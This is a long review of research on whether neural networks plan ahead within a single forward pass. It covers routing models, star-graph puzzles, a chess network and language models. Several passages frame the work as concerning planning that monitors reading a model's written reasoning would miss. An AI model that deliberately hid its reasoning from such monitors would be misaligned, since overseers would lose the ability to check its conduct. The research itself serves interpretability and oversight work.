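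LEHD's results depended on the angle between the old and new starts, as seen from the current point. At angles below 30°, its new tours scored 0.77 for the original order and 0.15 for the reverse order. Between 150° and 180°, the scores were 0.39 and 0.54, so LEHD often visited the remaining points in the opposite direction. POMO's score for the original order stayed at about 0.96 at every angle. AM's tours changed too, but did not favour the reverse order.

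This is causal evidence that LEHD takes the tour's endpoint into account. But the endpoint is part of the input, and swapping its vector before the decoder is much like giving the model a different endpoint. Like the goal swaps in the tree model, this experiment doesn't show that the model computes the steps in between.

### Changing later choices to shift the present one

The most important experiment in the study is a steering test. Suppose LEHD is about to choose K, and Q is its second choice. The researchers force it to take Q and let it continue, and it goes on to R, S, T and U. Then they return to the original state and force nothing. Instead, they change the vectors of R, S, T and U so that each looks more like a point LEHD will visit two, three, four or five steps from now:

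x′ = x + α w / ‖w‖²

Here x is the point's vector and w is the direction of the probe for that number of steps. The formula raises that probe's score by exactly α, which was 5 in the main experiment. The edit leaves the vectors of K and Q unchanged, so their scores can change only if later layers combine them with the edited points.

The edits shifted LEHD's preference from K towards Q. Changes of the same size in random directions and edits to points much further along the route had little effect. The same test gave a similar result in a delivery problem where vehicles with limited capacity make several round trips from a depot.

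The researchers changed only what the network represents about later choices, and the present choice moved in the predicted direction. Unlike the subgoal study, this one shows a future step shaping the present one, though only for LEHD.

The size of the effect is less clear, because the result is an average shift in the difference between two logits, not a count of how often LEHD switched to Q. The edits were also fairly large, about a quarter of the length of the original vectors. Askari and colleagues point out that the edited vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals, but this is only mildly reassuring given Liu and Chen's results on distance.

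It is also possible that LEHD doesn't represent an ordered route. R, S, T and U are usually close to Q, so the edits mark a whole area as worth visiting soon, and LEHD may favour Q because it leads into that area. LEHD would still be using information about later steps, though more crudely than if it followed a route. Researchers could test this by mixing up the order, so that U looks like the point two steps ahead and R like the point five steps ahead. If the order matters, the shift towards Q should be smaller.

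In another experiment, Askari and colleagues changed the map instead of the activations. In cases where LEHD gave its second choice a probability above 20%, they moved the points after Q closer together. This made LEHD more likely to choose Q, while the effect on POMO was much smaller. Moving the points further apart made no meaningful difference, which is odd if LEHD estimates the length of the route through Q, because a longer route should make it less likely to choose Q. A bias toward dense areas would explain the effect of moving the points together at least as well.

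LEHD learned all this from being trained to predict only the next point. Askari and colleagues suggest training it to predict several points at once, like multi-token prediction on star graphs, in the hope that it would plan further ahead.

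## Look-ahead depth measured from small transformers to large language models

Researchers can set the look-ahead depth of a star-graph puzzle exactly by choosing the length of its chains, whereas the depth of a routing problem is unknown. In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used star-graph puzzles to compare a transformer of 1.6 million parameters with large language models. The models had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers wanted to know how far a model can plan within a single forward pass, because people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning would miss that planning.

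### Equal chains and a single answer

The model reads the edges, the start and the goal, and outputs only the first node on the way to the goal. The depth Xu and colleagues report is d, the number of edges from start to goal.

Because the chains are equally long and only the start node branches, a model can't pick the right first node from its number of edges or the length of its chain. It can't use the Clever Hans cheat either, because it never outputs the rest of the path.

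The answer is d − 1 lookups back from the goal, so a model that reaches "three steps" has done two lookups and computed one intermediate node. The study leaves out d = 2, where a single lookup is enough. The edges in these puzzles are undirected, so a model that works backward also has to avoid returning to the node it just left.

The researchers trained each model on one depth d and one number of branches at a time. If a model succeeded at d = 3, they started again from its original weights at d = 4, and so on. The model's discovery ceiling is the last depth at which training succeeded.

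### What counts as success

With b branches, guessing among the start's neighbours is right 1/b of the time. To compare different values of b, Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy:

skill = (accuracy − 1/b) / (1 − 1/b)

A skill of 0 means guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tests used 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passes a depth if its skill is reliably above 0 for at least one of these branch counts, meaning that guessing would do as well less than once in 100,000 tries.

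This test is lenient. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, a model passes with 26 right answers. With 2,048 test graphs, the same calculation gives a passing accuracy of about 13%. The leniency makes little difference for the trained models, because nearly every run ended close to either 1 or 0. It matters more for models that were only prompted, and for them the test can also be too strict, as the GPT-5.4 results below show.

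### The ceilings

The table gives the number of branch settings, out of five, in which each trained model passed:

| Model | Training graphs | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, from scratch | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
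| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The small transformer reached three steps and the best fine-tuned models reached five. Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but also reached only three steps. It could handle more branches, though, and solved d = 3 with ten branches, where the small transformer failed. Graph size doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4o learned a 31-node graph with ten branches of three nodes but couldn't learn a 13-node graph with two branches of six.

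Xu and colleagues also enlarged the small transformer, one dimension at a time, up to 32 layers, 8 heads or a width of 512. None of these versions learned d = 4, and some did worse at d = 3.

I would not read the ceilings as exact.

Qwen 3-8B learned d = 4 with three, four, five and ten branches but stayed at chance with two. GPT-4o learned d = 5 with three, five and ten branches but not with four. Four branches can't be harder than both three and five, so whether a run finds the strategy seems to depend partly on luck. The paper gives one score per setting, and repeated runs might raise some of the maximum depths by one. The models also saw very different amounts of data, and GPT-4o saw the least, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, because performance drops from nearly perfect to chance when d increases by one.

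They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they prompted the March 2026 version with its hidden reasoning switched off. By their criterion it reached five steps without examples, and seven when the prompt contained three solved puzzles of the same shape. Its average skill was much less abrupt than that of the trained models:

| GPT-5.4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Three examples | 0.82 | 0.63 |

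The figure of five is too low, because GPT-5.4 has some ability at six steps even without examples. At d = 6 without examples, it got 25 of 100 graphs with ten branches right, one short of the threshold. Converting its skill scores in the other four settings back into right answers brings the total to about 207 out of 500. Guessing would average 138, and luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. With examples, GPT-5.4 still failed at eight steps.

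### Two stages of learning

Small and large models went through the same two stages in training. They first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which raised their accuracy to chance. Then each model either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones.

The two kinds of failure occur in different stages. With ten branches, the small transformer never finished the first stage and stayed less accurate than guessing. When the chains were too long, it finished the first stage but got stuck in the second. The large models failed only in the second stage. This fits the finding that scale helps with branches more than with steps. A larger model can easily find the start's neighbours in a long list, but training still gives it no credit for half of a backward path.

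### Depths beyond the training depth

A model can use a strategy at depths where it couldn't have discovered that strategy. Xu and colleagues took each language model trained on the hardest setting it had mastered and tested it at other depths without further training. The models were nearly perfect at depths up to the one they had trained on, and all but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed above chance at least one step beyond it.

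The paper gives inconsistent figures for the furthest any model generalised. The abstract gives eight steps. According to the main text, Qwen 3-32B generalised three steps beyond its training depth and GPT-4o four. Both models had mastered d = 5, so this comes to eight steps for Qwen and nine for GPT-4o. Eight is the safer figure because both the abstract and the main text support it.

GPT-4o could solve some six-step graphs after training on five-step graphs, but it learned nothing useful about them when trained on six-step graphs. Training on six-step graphs alone therefore missed a six-step solution that the model could learn. Xu and colleagues call this the difference between discovering a strategy and executing it.

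### Attention and wrong answers

The evidence about the small transformer's mechanism comes from its attention. The researchers measured the share of the final token's attention to the edge list that goes to edges on the path between goal and start. If attention were spread evenly, this share would be 1/b. It was almost exactly 1/b in the networks that failed at d = 4, and well above 1/b in those that solved d = 3 with three or more branches. Of these networks, the ones with four or five branches attended to the goal in early layers and to edges closer to the start in later layers.

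With two branches, the network solved d = 3 although its attention was evenly split, so a network can solve the puzzle without the attention pattern that the measure detects. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network follows one branch from the start and picks the other if the goal isn't on it. The measure also covers only the final token, so it would miss path merging at other positions, like that in Saparov and colleagues' models.

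The evidence that the large models work backward from the goal comes from their mistakes on graphs deeper than those they trained on. If the path is S–A–B–C–G, a model that has learned to go two lookups back from the goal will answer B, which is on the correct branch but not next to the start. Errors of this kind made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes, whereas models stuck in the first stage never made them. This is better evidence of working backward than the attention maps, because a model that searched forward from the start would be unlikely to stop partway along the correct branch. However, the models didn't simply use a fixed number of lookups, since those trained at d = 4 or 5 also solved shallower graphs.

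The 95% figure is slightly uncertain because the printed definition of an error on the right branch uses the number of branches where it should use their length. With ten branches, this definition would count many nodes on wrong branches as correct. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contains the same mistake, the percentages are too high.

The attention maps and the errors were both observed without an intervention. The small transformer has only eight attention heads, so it would be manageable to swap their outputs between matched graphs, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with their tree model.

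### Why other models search deeper

Saparov and colleagues' transformers searched up to 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of depths in training, which lets a network start on easy graphs and add one lookup at a time. A network trained only on d = 6 gets no reward until the whole chain of lookups works.

The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. Frydenlund points out that Saparov and colleagues didn't test star graphs on models with a causal mask, the kind Xu and colleagues used. Saparov and colleagues also trained on hundreds of millions of fresh graphs, while the small transformer here was trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times and could memorise them.

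Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model is a closer comparison. It has a causal mask, is about as small, and had a training set that was not much larger, yet it learned to climb five edges from the goal on paths of mixed length. So neither the mask nor the small training set can fully explain a ceiling of three. Training the small star-graph transformer on a mix of depths from 2 to 6, with everything else unchanged, would be the decisive test, but the paper doesn't include it.

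The paper includes two experiments that give the models more help during training. In one, the models learned to write the path backward from the goal until they reached the first node. All the language models learned this within 20 training updates, even at d = 20, with an average skill of at least 0.99. The small transformer succeeded in most settings but failed completely in some with five or ten branches. Xu and colleagues conclude that the task isn't inherently hard and that the bottleneck is discovering how to do it. But when a model writes out the path, each forward pass needs only one of the 19 lookups, so this experiment provides little evidence of how many a model can do in one pass.

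In the other, more informative experiment, the small transformer first learned to write the backward path. The researchers then removed the written nodes from the training targets one at a time, starting at the goal, until only the answer was left. With two branches, the network then solved d = 4, 5 and 6 in a single pass with a skill of at least 0.99. The same network couldn't learn d = 4 from answers alone, so its eight layers can implement a deeper strategy than it learns without the intermediate steps. With three or more branches, it still failed at d = 4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, but the gradual removal may instead have failed on harder graphs.

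Theoretical capacity is even less of a limit. By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, an eight-layer model with suitable weights could look 33 edges ahead, although their construction has no causal mask. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (November 2026), Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues reported that models trained on the same task with a different signal traced paths up to 31 steps back from the goal (d = 32). The ceiling therefore reflects the training rather than the models' capacity.

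### Does the earlier 50% result fit?

The next-token networks of Huang and colleagues stayed at 50% on star graphs with a d of 4, one step beyond the small transformer's limit, which is consistent with that limit. The result held with ten times the parameters and with five times the training graphs, so neither increase seems to raise the limit.

The Clever Hans cheat was available to those networks and might explain their failure by itself, so the failure isn't a clean confirmation. In the newer study, the small transformer fails at d = 4 even without the cheat, which weakens Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that the cheat is what makes the first step so hard to learn. Xu and colleagues present their success at d = 3 as contradicting that earlier work "in our setting", but the cheat was available only in the earlier setting, and they note that the earlier study didn't examine shallow depths.

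### Models newer than GPT-5.4

There seems to be no star-graph result yet for OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series. The nearest test is a chain of lookups. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a September 2026 post, reports that without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions with chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 got 63%. Ten lookups would correspond to d = 11 on a star graph, but following a single chain doesn't involve choosing a branch. Astra scored much lower on puzzles that require comparing options, with 31% on sudoku and 70% on Tower of London, a planning puzzle about moving balls between pegs.

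Facts that a model has to recall are harder to chain than facts in the prompt. Subramani tried 24 prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, also from September 2026, and put Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the name of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. When it also replaced "the Danube" with "the longest river through Einstein's birthplace", Astra fell to 20%. The test is informal, and a model may guess some answers without taking every step.

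A third test from that month used long chains of arithmetic on four variables. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, found that Astra could handle chains about four times as long as Sol before its accuracy fell to 50%. Some of this came from statistical tricks that predict the result without doing all the steps. On versions designed to block these tricks, every model did worse, and Astra could handle chains only about three times as long as Sol. Baert has no figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because Anthropic's system blocked the requests.

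Xu and colleagues wrote in April that the limit was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the strongest models. Five months later, Astra's results make that look doubtful for chains of lookups, but Astra may not be an ordinary transformer. It reportedly uses "recurrent depth", running some layers repeatedly before producing a token, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited this, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even so, Astra's scores can't be compared with GPT-5.4's seven steps as if both came from one pass through a fixed stack of layers.

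Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained four-layer transformers to decide which of two nodes is reachable from a root. The correct node was three to six edges away in training and seven to twelve in the test. Models that answered directly did well in training but poorly at greater distances. They relied heavily on how many edges ended at each candidate, an accidental cue in the generated graphs. So training on mixed depths doesn't guarantee search if the graphs offer an easier way to answer. Models that fed their last vector back in as the next input six times before answering generalised much better, and changing the number of edges at the candidates affected them far less.

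Cheng and Zhang tested the looped computation by patching. They built pairs of graphs in which swapping the ends of two edges makes the other candidate reachable, then moved one of the fed-back vectors from one run to the other. In the model that had to answer from these vectors alone, the patch could flip the answer early in the loop if the swapped edges were near the root, but only later if they were farther away. A search moving outward from the root would reach the edges in the same order. Keeping 8 of the loop's 20 components preserved most of the effect, which peaked at 63.9 percentage points compared with 69.9 in the full model. Random sets of eight mostly lost it.

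## Whether the findings carry over to large pretrained models

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave the same star graphs to a small transformer and to large language models, but they examined the internal computations of only the small one. The large models' wrong answers suggest that these models worked backward from the goal. Those answers can't show how the models did this, or whether they do anything similar with ordinary text.

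### The case for transfer

Large language models have attention heads and a residual stream, like the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues. A model thousands of times larger has the capacity to do anything that this 1.2-million-parameter network can do with those parts.

Some of the tree model's heads closely resemble heads in pretrained models. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the first head, which joins the two ends of each edge, to the "previous token heads" that others had found in language models. Deduction heads differ from the induction heads in those models mainly in the direction of the lookup, so a language model could plausibly learn both.

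Although the tree model was trained on next-token prediction with a causal mask, it learned to compute later nodes before earlier ones. So neither the usual training objective nor the usual architecture rules out look-ahead. Brinkmann and colleagues also expect their findings to "provide a basis for understanding more complex models".

### The case against

In the toy puzzles, the same token always represents a given node, so an attention head can find an edge by matching identical tokens. In ordinary text, "Mrs Chen", "Alice's boss" and "she" may all refer to the same person. A language model has to link these expressions before it can chain facts about her, and the layers it uses to link them are no longer available for the chain.

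The tree model also has only six heads, one per layer, so a single head does each job, and researchers can find and swap it. GPT-3, with 9,216 heads, could spread one lookup over dozens of them, and swapping any single head might then change nothing. Saparov and colleagues traced the parallel merging of reachable sets only in networks without a causal mask, so those networks differ from GPT-3 even more than the tree model does.

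The training data may matter more than any of the factors above. Researchers designed the puzzles so that no cue would give away the answer. Ordinary text is full of cues, most of which are usually right, so a network can predict much of it well without learning to search. Some of the puzzles can't be solved without look-ahead, so a model that solves them must have some form of it. We can't conclude the same about a model because it writes a good email.

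The toy models learn different algorithms depending on their training graphs. Some climb edge by edge, some merge sets, some look the answer up in a table, and some seem to compare distances. So it is hard to say which of these algorithms, if any, a network trained on trillions of words of text would learn.

### Three uses of a toy result

A result from a single trained toy network can prove that something is possible, and the tree model provides good evidence that a transformer can learn to look ahead within a forward pass.

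Toy studies can also help researchers decide what to look for in a large model. Researchers can't test every head for every conceivable function, but they can look for heads that return the start of an edge, or for partial paths stored at commas. The studies are useful for this even if most of these ideas turn out to be wrong for large models.

The studies give little support for the third use, predicting what a particular large model does or can't do. Such predictions have a poor record so far. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the star-graph failure to extend to story writing, but Frydenlund calls that expectation unfounded. Xu and colleagues expected the depth limit to last, and within five months that looked doubtful.

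The best test of how far the findings carry is to look for look-ahead in networks that nobody built to show it.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. In one forward pass, the network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 heads per layer and 109 million parameters. It keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token.

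Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, white gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and white mates with a rook on h4. The researchers call these the first, second and third moves. If the knight move can be found only by working through all three, d is 3, counting the move to be chosen. But researchers can't set d exactly in chess the way they can in a star graph.

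For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for instance by removing one piece. They picked alterations that changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's very little. Then they ran Leela on the original board, replaced one square's vector in one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1−p)).

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

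Two further interventions show how the network uses this information:

- In head 12 of layer 12, they set a single attention weight to zero, the one that lets the first move's landing square read from the third's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once did much less.
- Some heads attend along the moves of one type of piece. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, except from the rook's current square. Blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

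A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patches and blocks, unlike the probe, are causal evidence that the network uses the information stored at these squares.

These results don't show why h4 matters. Leela may have learned the whole combination as a visual pattern that includes an open line towards h4, in which case disrupting the activations at h4 would disrupt the pattern even without look-ahead. Filtering with the weaker network excludes patterns that both networks have learned, but not those that only Leela has learned. The result for the rook heads is harder to explain this way, because it depends on a piece that isn't on h4 yet. A useful test would be to insert a vector from a position where the mate comes on a different square and see whether Leela switches to the first move that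 prepares that mate.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the patching to later moves and concluded that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The evidence for the fifth move is fair, with clear effects in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. For the seventh, the probe's accuracy was low, though higher than for a random network. Head 12 in layer 12 has a narrower role than the study by Jenner and colleagues might suggest. It matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, as happened in 83% of their puzzles. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, no single head had a strong effect.

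Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each line a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. The two probabilities add up to about one, so anything that made the first line less likely would have this effect. Still, the result suggests that Leela holds information about both lines at once, and that the information about each line affects that line's first move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

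Some of the objections to the toy models don't apply to Leela. It has 360 attention heads, its developers built it to win games, and it could have relied on heuristics in most positions. But unlike an LLM, it has one token per square of the board and no causal mask. Its training also favours look-ahead unusually strongly, because the network learns to match the results of an explicit search. Jenner and colleagues present their results as an existence proof and write that the results "certainly don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs".

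### Correct look-ahead and a wrong move

Researchers who find a look-ahead mechanism may still be unable to predict the output from it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to each layer's activations to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

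The look-ahead seemed intact in the forgotten puzzles. Patches had the same pattern of effects as in solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so in most cases the final feed-forward network replaced it. The replacement was usually a quiet move, while 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice.

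Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the model give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. But in a general set of puzzles, the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved without it. So part of the gain probably comes from making the model more likely to sacrifice pieces in general, which helps in puzzles, rather than from removing an override.

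When the researchers ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, so the network wasn't just following its training here. A network can therefore have a working look-ahead mechanism, train on targets that agree with it, and still play a different move. The tree model uses a fallback rule when its climb isn't enough, whereas in these cases Leela's heuristic overrides a look-ahead that has already found the answer.

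This is bad news for predictions about language models, which have far more habits that could compete with a search.

### Later steps in language models

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) asked how far ahead language models plan and whether they consider alternatives. They trained their own models using the design of GPT-3 Small, the smallest GPT-3 model, rather than testing large pretrained models.

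Their method avoids probes. A second network compresses all the activations on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes. Another does the same for the final-layer activation from which the model picks a later token. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This value is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one gives more information about the other. They compare values only within an experiment, because the absolute values depend on the compression.

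On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was only about a fifth of its value for the next token, but on path-finding it stayed high. The paths had four or six nodes, so d was at most 3 or 5. On the shorter paths, the prompt's code was more informative about the second middle node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think this resembles working backward from the goal.

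The test for alternative paths used graphs with two correct paths and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, its encoding of the prompt held more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. For models trained on next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones.

None of this involves an intervention. A more basic problem with the measure is that the activations on the prompt include a copy of the prompt, which determines which paths are correct. Even if a model planned nothing and looked up each node only when it got there, its prompt activations would still be informative about later nodes. If they encoded only the goal's neighbours, they would also be more informative about the alternative path than about a decoy that never reaches the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning.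 For ordinary web text, they studied only where the information about upcoming tokens was located, and found it mostly in the last layers and the most recent part of the prompt.

A study of a larger model did include interventions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model sees the whole grid, reasons in writing and then outputs one move. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves from the activations at three tokens, either just before or just after the written reasoning:

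| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next one | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Random guessing is too low a baseline. If the goal lies below and to the right of the agent on an open grid, a guess of "down" or "right" will be correct about half the time, even without a plan. The figures from before the reasoning may therefore reflect only rough information about the goal's location. A separate probe did find a rough map of the grid, with about 70% of the cells correct.

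The interventions used pairs of 7 by 7 grids with different agent or goal positions and different best moves. They copied activations from one run to the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, at sites that included the grid itself and the tokens just before and just after the reasoning. Across 456 runs, the model never changed its move. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token right before the move, which is much like giving the model a different grid or a different answer.

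GPT-OSS-20B's upcoming moves can be decoded, but there is no causal evidence that the model uses this information. The failed patches are weak evidence against a plan because they swapped the position of the agent or the goal, which doesn't specifically test later moves. Also, if the original reasoning stayed in the text, the model could have read its move from there.

The best-known causal evidence from a large language model comes from a 2025 study of rhyme, cited by Arghal and colleagues. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a candidate rhyme word before it starts a line, and that suppressing or replacing this representation changes how the line ends. This is look-ahead, since the model also adapts the words leading up to the rhyme. However, it involves choosing a target and writing towards it, without the chain of lookups that the toy puzzles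 require.

### The toy findings one by one

The chess and grid-world studies didn't set out to test the mechanisms from the toy models, but some of their results come close:

| Toy finding | Nearest result in a larger model | Did it come from an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | Fine-tuned language models gave wrong answers partway along the correct chain (Xu and colleagues) | No. In Leela, blocking the route from the third move to the first is an intervention, but it doesn't reveal a chain |
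| Register tokens | Upcoming moves are decodable at tokens with no content of their own (Arghal and colleagues) | Yes, but single-layer patches there had no effect |
| Parallel merging of reachable sets | Leela holds information about two lines of play (Cruz) | Yes, but it didn't test for sets or merging |
| Fallback heuristics | A preference for safe moves overrides look-ahead in Leela (Sandmann and colleagues) | Yes, by steering, in a chess network |

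None of these results shows, by intervention, that a pretrained language model uses a mechanism found in a toy model. The experiments on fine-tuned Blocksworld planners don't show this either, because hiding a planner's earlier steps also hides where the blocks are.

Register tokens would be a good first thing to test in large pretrained models. Researchers could describe a family tree to a language model in sentences, ask for a distant ancestor, and check whether the activations at the full stops encode partial chains of ancestors. If they do, replacing a full stop's activation with one that encodes the same partial chain should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing it with one that encodes a different chain should change the answer predictably.

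### Whether full circuit accounts can scale

Brinkmann and colleagues came close to explaining a whole network, but it has only 1.2 million parameters, and nobody yet knows how it joins its partial paths. The computation needed for such work also rises steeply with model size. The method of Saparov and colleagues would need 60 million forward passes per feature to analyse one 1,000-token prompt in a 60-layer model, according to their formula.

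Two of the leading interpretability groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for thoughts they don't write down.

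This is only moderate evidence that full accounts can't scale. Lindsey gives urgency as a main reason, and a team can postpone a goal without thinking it impossible. But a full account has proved difficult even for these teams, which had more staff and computing power than almost anyone else.

Cammarata takes the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that older networks looked tangled largely because of fixable design problems. In one early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it is right, the parts of a large model will be easier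 to understand than many feared, but researchers would still have to work out how those parts together carry out a search.

Another approach translates activations into words instead of tracing a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like a probe's output, the description is only correlational evidence, and the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. But because the second model turns text into activations, researchers can edit a later step in the description, insert the rebuilt activation into the original model and see whether the next step it takes changes.

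Testing for look-ahead requires a guess about where a model stores a later step and an edit that changes only that step, but not a full account of the model's algorithm. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of Leela's algorithm, and their interventions are still informative. The same is true of the rhyme experiments. In a large model, the edit is harder than the guess, because it may produce the right answer through an abnormal pathway and few people could tell.

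### When a model can write out its steps

Large models may also have little need for deep look-ahead, because they can write out their steps, as the star-graph models did when they learned to write the path backward. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model can plan very well while each forward pass looks only a step or two ahead.

The grid-world results fit this. After GPT-OSS-20B had written its reasoning, its next move was easier to decode from its activations, but longer sequences of moves and the map of the grid were harder to decode. Decoding accuracy for the map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the wider surroundings towards the next action. If the text already contains the route, the model has less need to store it in its activations.

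Still, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The improvement could come from deeper look-ahead, better heuristics, or more facts that the model can recall in one step, and scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

To test whether a model looks ahead only when it can't write out its reasoning, researchers could give it the same planning puzzles with written reasoning switched on and off, and change its representation of a later step in both cases. If so, the edit should change the model's first step when written reasoning is off and have little effect when it is on. If the edit changes the first step in both cases, the model does at least some of its planning outside the written reasoning.
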